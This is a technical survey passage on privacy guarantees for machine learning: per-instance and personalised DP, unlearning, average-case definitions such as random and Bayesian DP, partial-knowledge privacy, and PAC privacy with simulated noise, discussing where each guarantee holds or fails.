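A bound on ε(D, x) holds against an attacker who knows D and x, sees all the models, and tries to tell whether x was in the data. It does not hold against an attacker who can choose or change the other records, because doing so replaces D with another dataset D*, and ε(D*, x) can be as large as the standard ε. For instance, the attacker might add many copies of x with a wrong label, so that the model never fits x and x's gradient stays at the clipping threshold.

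Thudi and colleagues state that attacks on a well-protected record must fail if the attacker lacks sufficient control over the possible training datasets. If the attacker can cause any of several datasets to be used, the bound has to hold for each. A hospital that trains on its own records may be able to rule out such control, but a company that trains on text from the public web can't, because anyone can publish a page that ends up in the data.

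The dataset can also change without an attacker. If the hospital retrains next year with new patients, or removes some at their request, every remaining record has a new ε(D, x). Yu and colleagues warn that deletions can weaken the privacy of the people who remain, and that people with a high ε may be the most likely to ask for deletion.

A per-instance bound also depends on the training algorithm. Annamalai and De Cristofaro raised their audit results by using worst-case starting weights. These define a different training process, so a per-instance bound estimated from ordinary starting weights would not cover it.

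A small ε(D, x) may also fail to hide what the record contains. Suppose an attacker knows that a patient took part in a study but not whether the patient has a rare disease. A healthy patient's record may be typical and leave almost no trace, while a record with the disease would be unusual and leave a clear one. The attacker can then infer from the missing trace that the patient is healthy, even though the healthy record has a tiny ε(D, x). Standard DP prevents this because it limits the trace of both possible records. Feldman and Zrnic note that a bound on an individual loss is not by itself a formal guarantee for the person, because the bound depends on the sensitive value.

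Wang states that per-instance privacy is a tool for analysis, not a replacement for DP. The trainer should keep the values confidential, since they reveal something about the whole dataset. The trainer also should not reduce the noise because ε(D, x) turned out to be small. The noise level would then depend on the data, and the result would be a different algorithm with different privacy losses. The same problem arises if a trainer measures the privacy losses, removes the most exposed records and trains again without accounting for that selection.

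### Budgets that people choose

Individual guarantees can be independent of the data. In *Have it your way*, Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues (2023) let each person choose an ε before training. The guarantee for a person's record then holds for every dataset that contains it, so an attacker who controls the other records cannot raise the promised ε. The algorithm as a whole satisfies standard DP at the largest ε anyone chose.

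Two methods adapt DP-SGD to give records different privacy budgets. The first, Sample, includes records with larger budgets in more batches. The second, Scale, gives those records a higher clipping threshold while keeping the noise the same for all records. Both set their parameters so that all the budgets run out at the same step.

In the main experiment, 34% of records had ε = 1, 43% had ε = 2 and 23% had ε = 3. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 52.8% with ε = 1 for everyone to 57.9% with Sample and 58.0% with Scale. On MNIST, Sample raised it from 96.8% to 97.8%. The trainer gains this accuracy by giving two thirds of the records weaker protection, instead of giving everyone the protection that the most cautious person wants. The gains are therefore not evidence that the standard accounting was too pessimistic.

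Records with larger privacy budgets were more vulnerable to attack. Boenisch and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with half of the records at ε = 10 and half at ε = 20, then ran a strong membership inference attack. The attack ranked a random member above a random non-member 53.7% of the time in the ε = 10 group and 58.1% in the ε = 20 group, where guessing would give 50%.

They also combined chosen budgets with Feldman and Zrnic's filter. On MNIST, raising ε from 0.30 to 0.31 for half of the records increased accuracy from 93.64% to 94.16%. This gain is surprisingly large, because in the original experiments, raising ε from 0.3 to 0.5 for every record added only 1.26 points. Differences in tuning may explain part of the gain.

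With Sample, how often one person's record enters batches depends on what everyone else chooses. The average sampling rate has to match the intended batch size, so if many people choose a small ε, the others must enter more batches. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (2026) identifies this as a weakness that colluding participants could exploit. For small budgets, ε is approximately proportional to the sampling rate divided by the noise, so in the mix above, a person with ε = 3 would enter batches roughly 1.6 times as often as the average record. If 54% of people chose ε = 1, 37% chose 2 and 9% chose 3, it would be about 1.9 times as often.

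The noise rises with the sampling rate, so the person's ε stays the same at the chosen δ. But one pair of ε and δ fixes only part of the attacker's error curve. Two combinations of sampling and noise can satisfy the same pair and still differ in how well they resist an attacker who accepts more or fewer false positives.

### Deciding what a model has to unlearn

Machine unlearning is meant to turn a trained model into one that could have come from training without a particular record, for example after a person asks for deletion. Per-instance privacy measures how much the results of training with and without that record differ. If ε(D, x) is small, the existing model is nearly as likely to have come from training without x as with it, so unlearning has little to remove.

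Thudi and colleagues use this in a simple procedure that keeps the current model as long as the accumulated per-instance loss of the deleted records stays within a limit, and otherwise retrains from scratch. The procedure satisfies a formal definition of unlearning even when deletion requests depend on earlier models. It currently saves no work, because estimating the loss takes several training runs, while retraining takes one. Each request handled without retraining also doubles the Rényi order needed for earlier requests, so the procedure may reach its limit after a few requests.

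Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, consider a cheaper method, which continues training on the remaining data with fresh noise. As in the final-model proofs, later noise gradually hides the influence of the old record. Leaving out constants, the Rényi divergence from a retrained model after k further steps is at most

(P + r) · e^(−ck) + r,

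where P is the per-instance loss of the deleted record, c is a rate that depends on the loss function and the order, and r measures how far the original training was from converging. Earlier analysis used the worst-case loss in place of P.

The number of steps therefore grows only with the logarithm of P. If r is small, a record with a hundredth of the loss needs about 4.6/c fewer steps. The term r does not shrink, so further training can't bring the model arbitrarily close to a retrained one if the original training stopped early. The theorem also requires a smooth loss with bounded slopes and training that used noise from the start. Anyone who kept a copy of the original model still has whatever information it revealed.

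In Sepahvand and colleagues' experiments, records with higher per-instance losses took more steps to unlearn. This held across several datasets and network designs, and also for fine-tuning without noise, which the theorem doesn't cover. The losses correlated strongly with measures of a record's difficulty that take less computation, but the groups of records they picked out were harder to unlearn than the groups those measures picked out. A rough estimate of P is enough to rank records this way. But a trainer who wanted to assure a particular person that a model had forgotten their record would need a proven upper bound on P, which a handful of training runs does not provide.

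## Guarantees for data drawn from an assumed distribution

A trainer can promise people an average-case guarantee before they hand over their data, because it covers any data drawn from an assumed distribution. A per-instance bound holds only for one record in one dataset, so it cannot be promised in advance. The trainer can add less noise with an average-case guarantee because it gives little or no protection to records and datasets that are very unlikely under the distribution.

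Assuming a distribution for the data can greatly reduce the noise needed to hide one record. For a mean, the noise depends on sensitivity, which is how far the mean moves when one record changes. If a measurement can take any value, the worst-case sensitivity is infinite and no finite amount of noise is enough. If the measurements follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, exchanging one record moves the mean of n records by only about σ/n on average, as Steinke and Ullman (2020) explain in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*. For the heights of 10,000 people with σ = 10 cm, that is about a thousandth of a centimetre. The sampling error of the mean is a tenth of a centimetre, so noise of a few thousandths would make no practical difference.

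### What each definition averages over

*Random Differential Privacy* (Hall, Rinaldo and Wasserman, 2011) considers n + 1 records drawn independently from an unknown distribution. The first n records form one dataset, and replacing the nth with the extra record gives its neighbour. An algorithm satisfies (ε, γ)-random DP if the pure DP inequality holds for such a pair with probability at least 1 − γ. The parameter γ allows the inequality to fail for some draws of the data, whereas δ in standard DP allows it to fail for some outputs. When the inequality fails for a pair, the definition sets no limit on the privacy loss.

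Random DP helps most with histograms that have many empty cells. Standard DP needs noise in every cell, so the total error grows with the number of cells k. Hall and colleagues leave the empty cells at zero, so the error grows only with the number of occupied cells. Their proof requires γ to be at least 2k/n. In one of their examples, 500 records occupy two of 25 cells, so γ would have to be at least 10%.

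If one person is alone in a cell, an attacker who knows all the other records can see which cell that person is in. Hall and colleagues acknowledge this and present random DP as a way to study the trade-off between privacy and accuracy, not as a replacement for standard DP. *Adjusting Queries to Statistical Procedures Under Differential Privacy* (2021) later used random DP to obtain smaller confidence regions for normally distributed data.

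On-average KL privacy goes further and averages over the dataset, the record and the output. Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016) define it in *On-Average KL-Privacy and its equivalence to Generalization for Max-Entropy Mechanisms* by the condition

E[KL(A(Z) ‖ A(Z′))] ≤ ε,

where Z is a random dataset, Z′ is the same dataset with one record replaced by a new random one, and KL is the privacy loss averaged over outputs. Averaging over outputs already makes the number much smaller. If a record shifts a result by a tenth of the scale of the Laplace noise (a common alternative to Gaussian noise), the worst-case loss is 0.1 but the average loss is 0.005. The two kinds of ε are therefore not directly comparable.

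Wang and colleagues prove that this average equals the generalisation gap for a large class of algorithms that choose a model at random, favouring models that fit the data well. The gap is the difference between a model's expected error on new records and on its training records. The simplest membership inference attack exploits this gap, so the average indicates how well that attack works on a typical record. The average can still be low when one person is badly exposed. If one record in 1,000 has an average privacy loss of 10 and the rest have none, the overall average is 0.01, although a loss of 10 multiplies the attacker's odds by about 22,000.

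*Typical Stability* (Bassily and Freund, 2016) is much stricter in one respect, because it requires any two datasets from the distribution, apart from a share ν of unlikely ones, to give nearly the same distribution of outputs, even if they have no records in common. The noise must therefore cover the usual variation in the result between samples. For the mean height, that variation is a tenth of a centimetre, or 100 times the average effect of one record. The definition also allows records to depend on one another. Bassily and Freund use it mainly to prevent overfitting when an analyst asks a series of questions about the same data, and they do not study its privacy applications.

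Other definitions rely on uncertainty about the data instead of added noise. *Coupled-Worlds Privacy* (Bassily, Groce and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of Facebook publishing the exact average income of its users. Standard DP forbids this because the release contains no noise, but an attacker could learn one user's income only by knowing the total income of millions of others very precisely. An earlier definition, noiseless privacy, formalises this argument. It fixes one person's record and the attacker's knowledge, lets the other records vary at random, and requires the distribution of outputs to be nearly the same whatever the fixed record contains.

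Noiseless privacy also forbids some general findings. Suppose everyone's record is close to a common value, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Publishing that value reveals roughly what each person's record contains, even for people who took no part. Bassily and colleagues do not count this as a privacy violation, just as a study linking smoking to cancer does not violate the privacy of every smoker. Their definition, distributional DP, compares the real release with one that a simulator produces without the person's record. Publishing the common value satisfies this definition because leaving out one record almost never changes the result.

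Coupled-worlds privacy, the general framework behind distributional DP, lets the designer choose what is secret and what data to withhold from the simulator, such as all the records from a student's school. Bassily and colleagues prove that an exact sum can satisfy distributional DP with a δ that shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows. Their theorem assumes that the values are independent and lie in a bounded range, with a probability density above some positive minimum throughout that range.

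| Definition | Other records | Record that changes | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DP | Every possible dataset | Every possible record | Every event, apart from δ |
| Random DP | Random, with failures counted in γ | Random, with failures counted in γ | Every event |
| On-average KL privacy | Averaged | Averaged | Averaged |
| Typical stability | All typical datasets | Any number of records may change | Every event, apart from a small allowance |
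| Noiseless and distributional DP | Random, and serve as noise | Every value the distribution allows | Every event, apart from δ |
| Bayesian DP | Not averaged | Random, with failures counted in δ | Failures counted in the same δ |

### Bayesian DP for machine learning

Triastcyn and Faltings (2019), in *Bayesian Differential Privacy for Machine Learning*, apply average-case privacy to DP-SGD. Their motivating case, as for per-instance privacy, is a town with one extremely rich resident, who needs far more noise than anyone else. Bayesian DP therefore adds a smaller ε for typical records to the standard ε that covers everyone. If x is a random record from a distribution μ, the stronger form of the definition requires

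Pr[privacy loss for x ≥ ε_μ] ≤ δ_μ,

where the probability is over both the training noise and the choice of x. The allowance δ_μ thus includes unusual people as well as unusual outputs.

The accounting replaces the clipping threshold C with the gradients of sampled records:

1. At each step, the accountant computes the Rényi divergence D between the update with and without each sampled record.
2. It averages exp(TλD) over these records, where T is the number of training steps and λ is the Rényi order minus 1.
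3. It adds a safety margin in case the sample underestimates the true average, then takes the logarithm and divides by T. The result is the privacy cost of the step.
4. It adds up the costs of all steps and calculates ε_μ = (total cost + ln(1/δ_μ))/λ.

The factor T in the second step is there because the same person's record is at risk throughout training. An earlier version of the paper by Triastcyn and Faltings left it out and multiplied the averages from separate steps, which would be correct if each step involved a new random person. Suppose that half of all records have λD = 1 at every step and the other half have no loss. After ten steps, the correct logarithm of the average is ln(½ + ½e¹⁰), or about 9.3, but the earlier formula gives only 6.2. The version published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2020 corrected this, and the claimed gains became smaller:

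| Dataset | Standard ε | ε_μ, earlier version | ε_μ, 2020 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.2 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.0 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The 2020 version also used a much smaller δ_μ, 10⁻¹⁰ instead of the earlier version's 10⁻⁵. Because δ_μ is a failure probability averaged over people, a value of 10⁻¹⁰ means that at most one record in 100,000 can have a failure probability above 10⁻⁵. Triastcyn and Faltings can therefore say that ε_μ holds at δ = 10⁻⁵ for 99.999% of the distribution. With δ_μ = 10⁻⁵, the same argument does not guarantee this for any share of records.

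The safety margin is a weak point in the 2020 version too, because it is proportional to the spread of the sampled values and almost vanishes if the sampled records all have similar losses. If 1% of records are outliers and the accountant samples 100 records, the sample will contain no outliers 37% of the time, and the estimate can then be far too low. The accounting assumes a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁵, which holds only if the values follow a convenient distribution.

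Later measurements also make the CIFAR-10 result, an ε of 0.76 for nearly every record, hard to believe as a general finding. Yu and colleagues computed individual ε values for DP-SGD and found them close to the worst case for at least half of the records. The training set-ups differed, but the gap between the two results is very large. Triastcyn and Faltings also used less noise for the Bayesian guarantee in some experiments, so the two values of ε do not always describe the same model. The reported gains are therefore not a reliable estimate of how much averaging lowers ε.

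### A billionaire in the sample

Steinke and Ullman imagine that someone computes the average wealth of 100 Amazon employees who tested positive for COVID-19 and gets over a billion dollars. Anyone who sees the figure can guess that Jeff Bezos is one of them. Noise chosen on the assumption that wealth follows a normal distribution with an ordinary spread would have been far too small to hide his presence.

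Random DP can fail to protect outliers even when the assumed distribution is correct. Suppose the publisher correctly assumes that one person in a million has $100 billion and that everyone else has comparatively little. The privacy inequality then fails only if one of the two exchanged records belongs to such a person, which happens with probability of about two in a million. Random DP with γ = 10⁻⁵ tolerates a higher failure probability than that, so the guarantee can hold for a release that exposes every billionaire in the sample.

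On-average KL privacy gives a similar result. If the noise has a standard deviation of $1 million, the billionaire shifts the average of 100 people by $1 billion, or 1,000 times the noise. That person's average privacy loss is about 500,000, but the average over all exchanges is about 1. Bayesian DP with δ_μ = 10⁻¹⁰ must cover a one-in-a-million person, but a privacy accountant that estimates the privacy loss from a few thousand records would almost never have such a person in its sample.

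Steinke and Ullman concede that the example is a little contrived, since nobody should use the plain mean for such skewed data. But an analyst who notices the mistake and switches to the median cannot withdraw the information that has already leaked.

### A query built from one person's features

In Steinke and Ullman's other example, the assumed distribution is exactly right. Each of n people has d features and a secret label, all of which are +1 or −1 by independent fair coin tosses. An analyst chooses a weight w_j for each feature and asks for

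q = Σ_i label_i · (w₁x_i1 + … + w_d x_id),

where x_ij is feature j of person i. This is close to measuring how well a linear model with those weights predicts the labels, which is an ordinary thing to ask.

Suppose each weight is +1 or −1 and the analyst chooses the weights without knowing anyone's features. The terms for each person then mostly cancel, and a typical person contributes about √d to the total. An average-case guarantee would therefore allow noise proportional to √d, while standard DP requires noise proportional to d, the largest possible contribution.

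Suppose the analyst is an attacker who knows the d features of one person, the target, and uses them as the weights. Each feature squared is 1, so the target contributes d times their secret label. Everyone else contributes a random amount, with a combined standard deviation of about √(nd). With n = 100 and d = 10,000, the target contributes +10,000 or −10,000, the other people add random variation of about 1,000, and the average-case noise adds about 100. The sign of the answer reveals the label with near certainty. The attack works when d is much larger than n. Noise proportional to d would stop it.

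The attacker does not need to know the features exactly. If the weights match 75% of the target's features, the target's contribution is still 5,000, or five times the variation from everyone else. Steinke and Ullman note that a relative's genome might be close enough. They also say that a similar attack works with more general queries when d is only about the logarithm of n.

### Assumptions about nature and about the attacker

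The data in this example are random and independent, so a statistician could safely use that assumption to analyse them. The assumption about the attacker fails, because the attacker knows the features and can choose a query that depends on them. Steinke and Ullman argue that putting a distribution in a privacy definition always means assuming something about what the attacker knows, even if the designer took the distribution from an ordinary statistical model of the data.

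Noiseless and distributional DP assume that the attacker is uncertain about other people's records. Random and Bayesian DP let the attacker know all of those records, but treat the target's record as a random draw independent of the query. *Why not differential privacy?*, a post on privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines's blog, makes a similar distinction. Averaging over people may leave someone with unusual data unprotected, while assuming a weaker attacker requires a model of what every possible attacker knows.

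A small error in a statistical model may weaken privacy even if it doesn't harm accuracy. Steinke and Ullman describe measurements from two testing centres, one of which rounds to whole numbers while the other reports two decimal places. A normal distribution still models the data well enough to estimate the mean, but if the exact mean is released, its decimals can reveal that someone went to the second centre.

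An assumption about the attacker can also become false after the release. An employer who learns that two employees have expensive medical conditions cannot identify them from the number alone, but may be able to later, when healthy colleagues mention their own medical status. *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) likewise argues that future releases can invalidate a designer's assumptions about what the attacker knows. A trainer who publishes a model cannot control what other organisations will publish about the same people.

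### Stating what the attacker does not know

Desfontaines's doctoral thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, points out that adding noise to an election result would be unacceptable, yet few people think an exact tally threatens the secrecy of the vote. Standard DP gives no guarantee for an exact tally, so it cannot express why publishing one seems safe. In *Differential privacy with partial knowledge*, Desfontaines, Krahmer and colleagues (2019) argue that the designer should state the attacker's uncertainty explicitly and calculate what follows from it.

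In a referendum with ten million voters, an attacker knows 99% of the votes and thinks each of the remaining 100,000 has between a 10% and 90% chance of being a "yes". Each unknown vote is then equivalent to a form of randomised response, in which the voter follows a fair coin with probability 20% and otherwise votes "yes" with some other probability. The unknown votes therefore contain about 20,000 coin tosses, which vary the tally by about 70 votes and hide the effect of a single vote.

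Desfontaines and colleagues derive a theorem from this idea that gives ε of about 0.15 at δ = 10⁻⁷. Earlier results for voters with different probabilities had a δ of order 1/√n, which is far too large to be useful. The simple formula does not apply with only 1,000 unknown votes and δ = 10⁻⁵, but a numerical calculation gives tighter bounds.

Their paper also shows that a partial-knowledge definition can easily go wrong. If every record in a dataset has an exact duplicate, distributional DP counts publishing the entire dataset as perfectly private, because the simulator can restore a missing record from its copy. Noiseless privacy can treat a better-informed attacker as less dangerous. In the example with a common value of +1 or −1, this happens because an attacker who already knows the value learns little from the release.

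To prevent this, Desfontaines and colleagues require the attacker's knowledge to be independent of the secret. If couples tend to vote alike, the designer can either protect both votes together, assuming the attacker knows neither, or let the attacker know one partner's vote and protect only whether the other partner agreed. Under either choice, an attacker who knows one partner's vote can still infer something about the other's, but the designer has to state this limit.

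The designer also has to say whether the attacker can influence the data. Suppose that 1,000 people vote, almost nobody votes "yes", and the organisers publish the number of "yes" votes only if it exceeds 100. An attacker who only knows 100 of the votes learns almost nothing, because the organisers almost certainly won't publish the number. But an attacker who controls 100 votes can make them all "yes", so that one more "yes" from the target triggers publication. Desfontaines and colleagues define privacy separately for passive and active attackers, and prove that the two definitions are equivalent for simple counts and sums of independent records when the attacker's known records are fixed.

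This approach would have exposed the problem with the weighted query, but only if the designer had thought to include an attacker who knows the target's features. With that attacker included, noise proportional to √d no longer meets the definition when d is much larger than n. The thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* concludes that robust results are hard to obtain without brittle assumptions about the attacker's uncertainty. Also, two releases that are each safe under such assumptions can be unsafe together.

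Partial-knowledge definitions are more reliable for showing that something is unsafe than for showing that it is safe. The thesis proves that a class of tools for counting distinct users cannot protect privacy even if the attacker starts out completely uncertain about the data. This result does not depend on correctly guessing how little the attacker knows.

### Worst-case privacy with average-case accuracy

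Steinke and Ullman recommend using the assumed distribution to analyse accuracy and leaving it out of the privacy guarantee. The trainer designs an algorithm that is private for every dataset and accurate for data drawn from the assumed distribution. If the assumption is wrong, the result may be inaccurate, but the privacy guarantee still holds.

For example, to estimate the mean height of 10,000 people, an analyst fixes a 100 cm range that should contain everyone's height and moves any value outside it to the nearest end. One record can then change the mean by at most 0.01 cm, whatever it contains. For pure DP at ε = 1, the analyst adds Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 0.014 cm. Since the sampling error is 0.1 cm, the noise increases the total error by only about 1%. An average-case definition would require roughly a tenth as much noise, but the reduction in total error would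 be too small to notice.

The analyst can protect the billionaire in the same way, by capping each person's wealth at $10 million. No one can then change the average of 100 people by more than $100,000, and noise of a suitable size can hide that change. If no one in the sample has more than $10 million, the cap does not affect the mean. Steinke and Ullman cite several methods from 2018 to 2020 that use this approach to estimate means and covariances accurately from unbounded data without weakening the privacy guarantee.

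Worst-case privacy still reduces accuracy when the dataset is small relative to the number of features. In the weighted query with 100 people and 10,000 features, noise of about 10,000 would be ten times the query's natural variation of 1,000. This loss of accuracy is unavoidable if the analyst may choose any weights, because an accurate answer would reveal the label. With a million people, the natural variation is 100,000, so the same noise is only a tenth of it.

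DP-SGD already follows this approach. The trainer chooses the clipping threshold C to suit typical gradients, and a poor choice reduces accuracy without weakening the privacy guarantee. Clipping limits how far a record can move the model but not in which direction, so DP-SGD has to add noise in every direction, including those in which typical data would hardly move the model. In a large network, this noise reduces accuracy much more than it does for a single mean. PAC privacy instead runs the algorithm on sampled data to measure how much the output varies.

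## PAC privacy, which sets the noise by simulation

PAC privacy limits an attacker's success at a stated task, and the trainer sets the noise by simulation. The initials stand for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, define the guarantee through a game:

1. The trainer draws a dataset X from a distribution D and runs an algorithm M on it.
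2. The attacker knows D and M and has unlimited computing power. After seeing the output M(X), the attacker makes a guess about X.
3. The guess wins if it meets a stated criterion, such as getting one record's membership right or reconstructing a record to within a given error.

The algorithm is PAC private if no attacker can win with more than a chosen probability.

For membership inference, the trainer usually takes a fixed pool of records and trains on a random half of it. The attacker knows the whole pool and tries to tell whether a given record is in that half. Without seeing the output, the attacker is right 50% of the time.

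### From information to success

The proof uses mutual information, which measures how much the output reduces uncertainty about the data on average. An attacker's guess is a form of processing applied to the output, and processing cannot add information. If the best guess wins with probability p₀ before the release and p after it, then

p · ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ I(X; M(X)),

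where the right-hand side is the mutual information in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. One information budget therefore limits every attack at once, and the limit for each depends only on how easy the task was beforehand.

| Information budget (nats) | Highest success from 50% | Highest success from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 52% | 1.5% |
| 0.02 | 60% | 3.6% |
| 0.11 | 73% | 8.5% |
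| 0.25 | 84% | 14% |
| 1 | no limit | 36% |

A fair coin toss contains only ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of information, so a budget of 1 nat does not limit how far an adversary can improve on a 50% guess.

### Measuring the variation and adding noise

Suppose the output is a single number. The trainer draws many datasets from D, runs the algorithm on each and computes the variance V of the results. Adding Gaussian noise with variance V/(2B) is enough to meet a budget of B nats. If V is 4 and B is 0.02, the noise variance is 4/(2 × 0.02) = 100, so the noise has a standard deviation of 10, five times that of the original output. With this noise, seeing the output raises an adversary's chance of guessing correctly from 50% to at most about 60%.

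This works for any algorithm because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance. The information in the noisy output is its entropy minus the entropy of the noise, so Gaussian noise of variance N leaves at most ½ ln(1 + V/N) nats, or 0.0196 in the example. The trainer needs to know V but not how the algorithm works. Standard DP instead needs the worst-case sensitivity, and nobody knows how to calculate a useful value for ordinary neural network training without clipping.

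When the output is a list of numbers, the trainer measures the variance in each direction and adds more noise where the variance is larger. If the variances along the main directions are λ₁, λ₂, …, the noise in direction i has variance √λᵢ · (√λ₁ + √λ₂ + …)/(2B). With variances of 4 and 1 and the same budget B = 0.02, the noise variances are 150 and 75. A direction in which the output never changes gets no noise, whereas DP-SGD adds noise in every direction.

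An algorithm whose output barely depends on which records it received therefore needs little noise. Xiao and Devadas trained a small network with 24,790 weights on random halves of MNIST and found that the noise needed for a budget of 1 nat lowered accuracy only from 94.8% to 93.5%. But a budget of 1 nat doesn't limit how accurately an adversary can guess whether one chosen person's record was used, and tightening it to 0.02 nats would require about seven times as much noise. Xiao and Devadas prove tighter limits for independent records when the algorithm ignores their order. If each record is one of 100 equally likely values, the general formula allows 36% success at identifying a record with a budget of 1 nat, while the tighter limit allows only 6% in a dataset of 50 records. The tighter limit divides the information among the records, so it applies to an average record, not a chosen outlier.

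A limited number of runs can underestimate the variance, so Xiao and Devadas add extra noise and state the confidence with which the budget holds. Shaped noise needs more runs as the number of values in the output grows. A procedure that takes less computation measures only the distance between pairs of outputs, but it adds equal noise in all directions. For the average of the CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 1 nat, the typical length of the noise was 0.28 with shaping and 3.94 without.

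### Queries that depend on earlier answers

If a trainer fixes all the releases in advance and adds independent noise to each, the privacy budgets of the releases add up. Simulating the releases together can reduce the noise required. In an example with 100 hospital patients, two sets of averages with a budget of 0.5 nats each required noise with a combined length of 7.32. Simulating them together with a budget of 1 nat reduced this to 4.57.

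Simple addition fails when users choose each query after seeing earlier answers, as they do with a prediction service. Suppose the training set is one of 128 equally likely subsets, and earlier answers have narrowed it down to two. The attacker asks for a number that is +1 for one of these two subsets, −1 for the other, and 0 for the remaining 126. The variance across all 128 subsets is only 1/64, so a budget of 0.02 gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.6, and the attacker identifies the right subset about 95% of the time. The variance across the two plausible subsets is 1, so the noise should have a standard deviation of 5, which would reduce the attacker's success rate to 58%.

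*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) describes the earlier solution, from Xiao's 2024 doctoral thesis. It limits each release to b nats under the assumed distribution and to a larger amount b′ under every possible distribution. If B is the total so far, the next release adds b + b′√(2B) or b′, whichever is smaller. When b′ is close to b, the total grows linearly with the number of releases, but the noise has to cover the worst case, much as in DP. When b′ is much larger than b, the total grows with the square of the number of releases.

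Zhu and colleagues avoid this choice by tracking what the attacker could have learned. The trainer keeps a probability for each possible training set, all equal at the start. For every query, the trainer:

1. computes the answer that each possible training set would give,
2. measures the variance of these answers, weighted by the current probabilities,
3. adds noise for a budget of b and releases the noisy answer, and
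4. updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule.

An attacker who knows the whole system can do no better than these probabilities, so each answer reveals at most b nats on average, given everything released before it. After T queries the total is at most bT, however the attacker chose them. The proof assumes that the attacker learns about the training set only through the answers. At 2⁻³² nats per query, a million queries reveal at most 0.00023 nats, which limits membership inference accuracy to 51.08%.

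### Private predictions

To make this practical, Zhu and colleagues draw 128 subsets so that each record is in exactly 64 of them, and train a model on each. One of the 128, chosen at random, is the real model. It answers every query, and the others only help to set the noise. With so few possibilities, the trainer can calculate the variance exactly. Accuracies in per cent were:

| Task | All data, no noise | Half the data, no noise | 2⁻⁸ nats per query | 2⁻³² nats per query |
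|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 87.39 | 87.17 | 86.68 | 85.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.37 | 95.80 | 93.52 | 87.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.02 | 77.79 | 75.56 | 56.11 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87.10 | 85.13 | 84.46 | 69.10 |

Accuracy hardly changes between 2⁻¹⁶ and 2⁻³², even though the noise variance on contested queries grows by a factor of 65,000, because the system releases only a label. If all 128 models choose the same label, their votes don't vary, so the answer needs no noise. If even one model disagrees, noise at 2⁻³² is thousands of times larger than the difference between the votes, and the answer is close to a random choice among the labels the models proposed. More noise can't make a random choice less accurate. When Zhu and colleagues instead added noise to the models' confidence scores, which differ slightly on every image, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 33.41%.

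They also ran the best possible decision rule for an attacker who knows all 128 subsets. After a million queries at 2⁻²⁴ nats each, the attacker was right 50.47% of the time, below the formula's limit of 67.09%. At 2⁻¹⁶ nats each, where the formula no longer gives a limit, the attacker was right 64.86% of the time. The attacker chose queries at random from the pool, so one who chose them well might come closer to the limit.

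A finite privacy budget runs out, but the answers can train a new model that the trainer can release without restriction. Zhu and colleagues had the private system label 210,000 public ImageNet pictures. Only 58.66% of the labels were right, because the pictures differ from those in CIFAR-10. They then used a statistical filter that discards doubtful answers based on the known noise level. It kept 40% of the pictures, and more than 95% of their labels were correct. A model trained on these pictures reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with membership inference success limited to 50.49%. It did better than the private system because the filter had removed most of the random answers.

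### Text generation and databases

Generating text is harder because every word fragment, or token, is a separate release and becomes part of the next query. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, apply the method to GPT-2-small. They use 128 adapters, which are small add-ons to the model trained on overlapping halves of a private text collection. At each step the public model proposes candidate tokens, each adapter votes for one, and the amount of disagreement determines how much noise is added. Text generation ordinarily picks tokens partly at random, so all the adapters use the same random numbers to keep that randomness from making them disagree when they have learned the same thing.

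At 2⁻³² nats per token, the system kept at least 74% of the improvement from fine-tuning. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also estimated the leakage directly from the tracked probabilities, and it was about 17% of the budget charged. They compared the system with PMixED, a DP method that pulls the private models' predictions towards those of a public model. At equal limits on membership inference, their system kept 98% of its noise-free improvement for up to a million tokens, while PMixED kept at most 56% and fell to between 1% and 3% at a million tokens.

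They also forced some of the adapters to memorise a canary text. Its membership was undetectable, but the system still produced the text, about equally often whether or not the real adapter had memorised it. This is probably because the noise can lead the system to select a token that only other adapters voted for. The guarantee hides which half of the pool is real, but the 128 adapters together were trained on the whole pool.

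The database system PAC-DB runs each query on 128 random halves of the customers, together with their orders and other linked rows. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (Battiston, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gets the same kind of answer from one pass over the data. It converts each customer's key into 64 random-looking bits, and bit j determines whether that customer is in sample j. A query then takes roughly twice as long as it would without privacy, rather than as long as 128 runs. The system rejects queries that would return protected values for individual customers.

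Battiston and colleagues resample for every query, so the privacy budget applies to each query rather than to a whole session. This makes accounting easy, but a user who repeats a query gets a fresh sample and fresh noise each time, and the average of the answers approaches the exact total for the whole table. A per-query budget doesn't account for this leakage. Zhu and colleagues keep the same secret subset throughout because, with resampling, almost every record would soon be used at least once.

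### Residual-PAC

*Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) proves that the Gaussian formula is exact only when the noisy output is Gaussian. Otherwise the formula overstates the leakage, and the trainer adds more noise than the budget requires. The paper's alternative, Residual-PAC, sets a minimum for the uncertainty about the data that must remain after the release. For a given data distribution, this uncertainty and the information released add up to a constant, so the new definition mainly changes how the trainer finds the noise.

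Their method trains a neural network to reconstruct the data from the noisy output, and adjusts the noise until the network's error reaches the target. In tests on four classifiers, where the secret was the input to be classified rather than the training data, it used less noise and kept higher accuracy than two Gaussian procedures at the same budgets. It also needed less noise for the means of two small datasets than a DP method with the same limit on membership inference.

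If the reconstruction network is weaker than the best possible attacker, it overstates the remaining uncertainty, and the noise is then too small for the guarantee to hold. Zhang and Vorobeychik's theory suggests that the savings should shrink at strict budgets, because large noise makes any output nearly Gaussian. In their tests on means, the savings instead grew as the budget tightened. They attribute this to unstable variance estimates in small datasets, but a weak reconstruction network would produce the same pattern.

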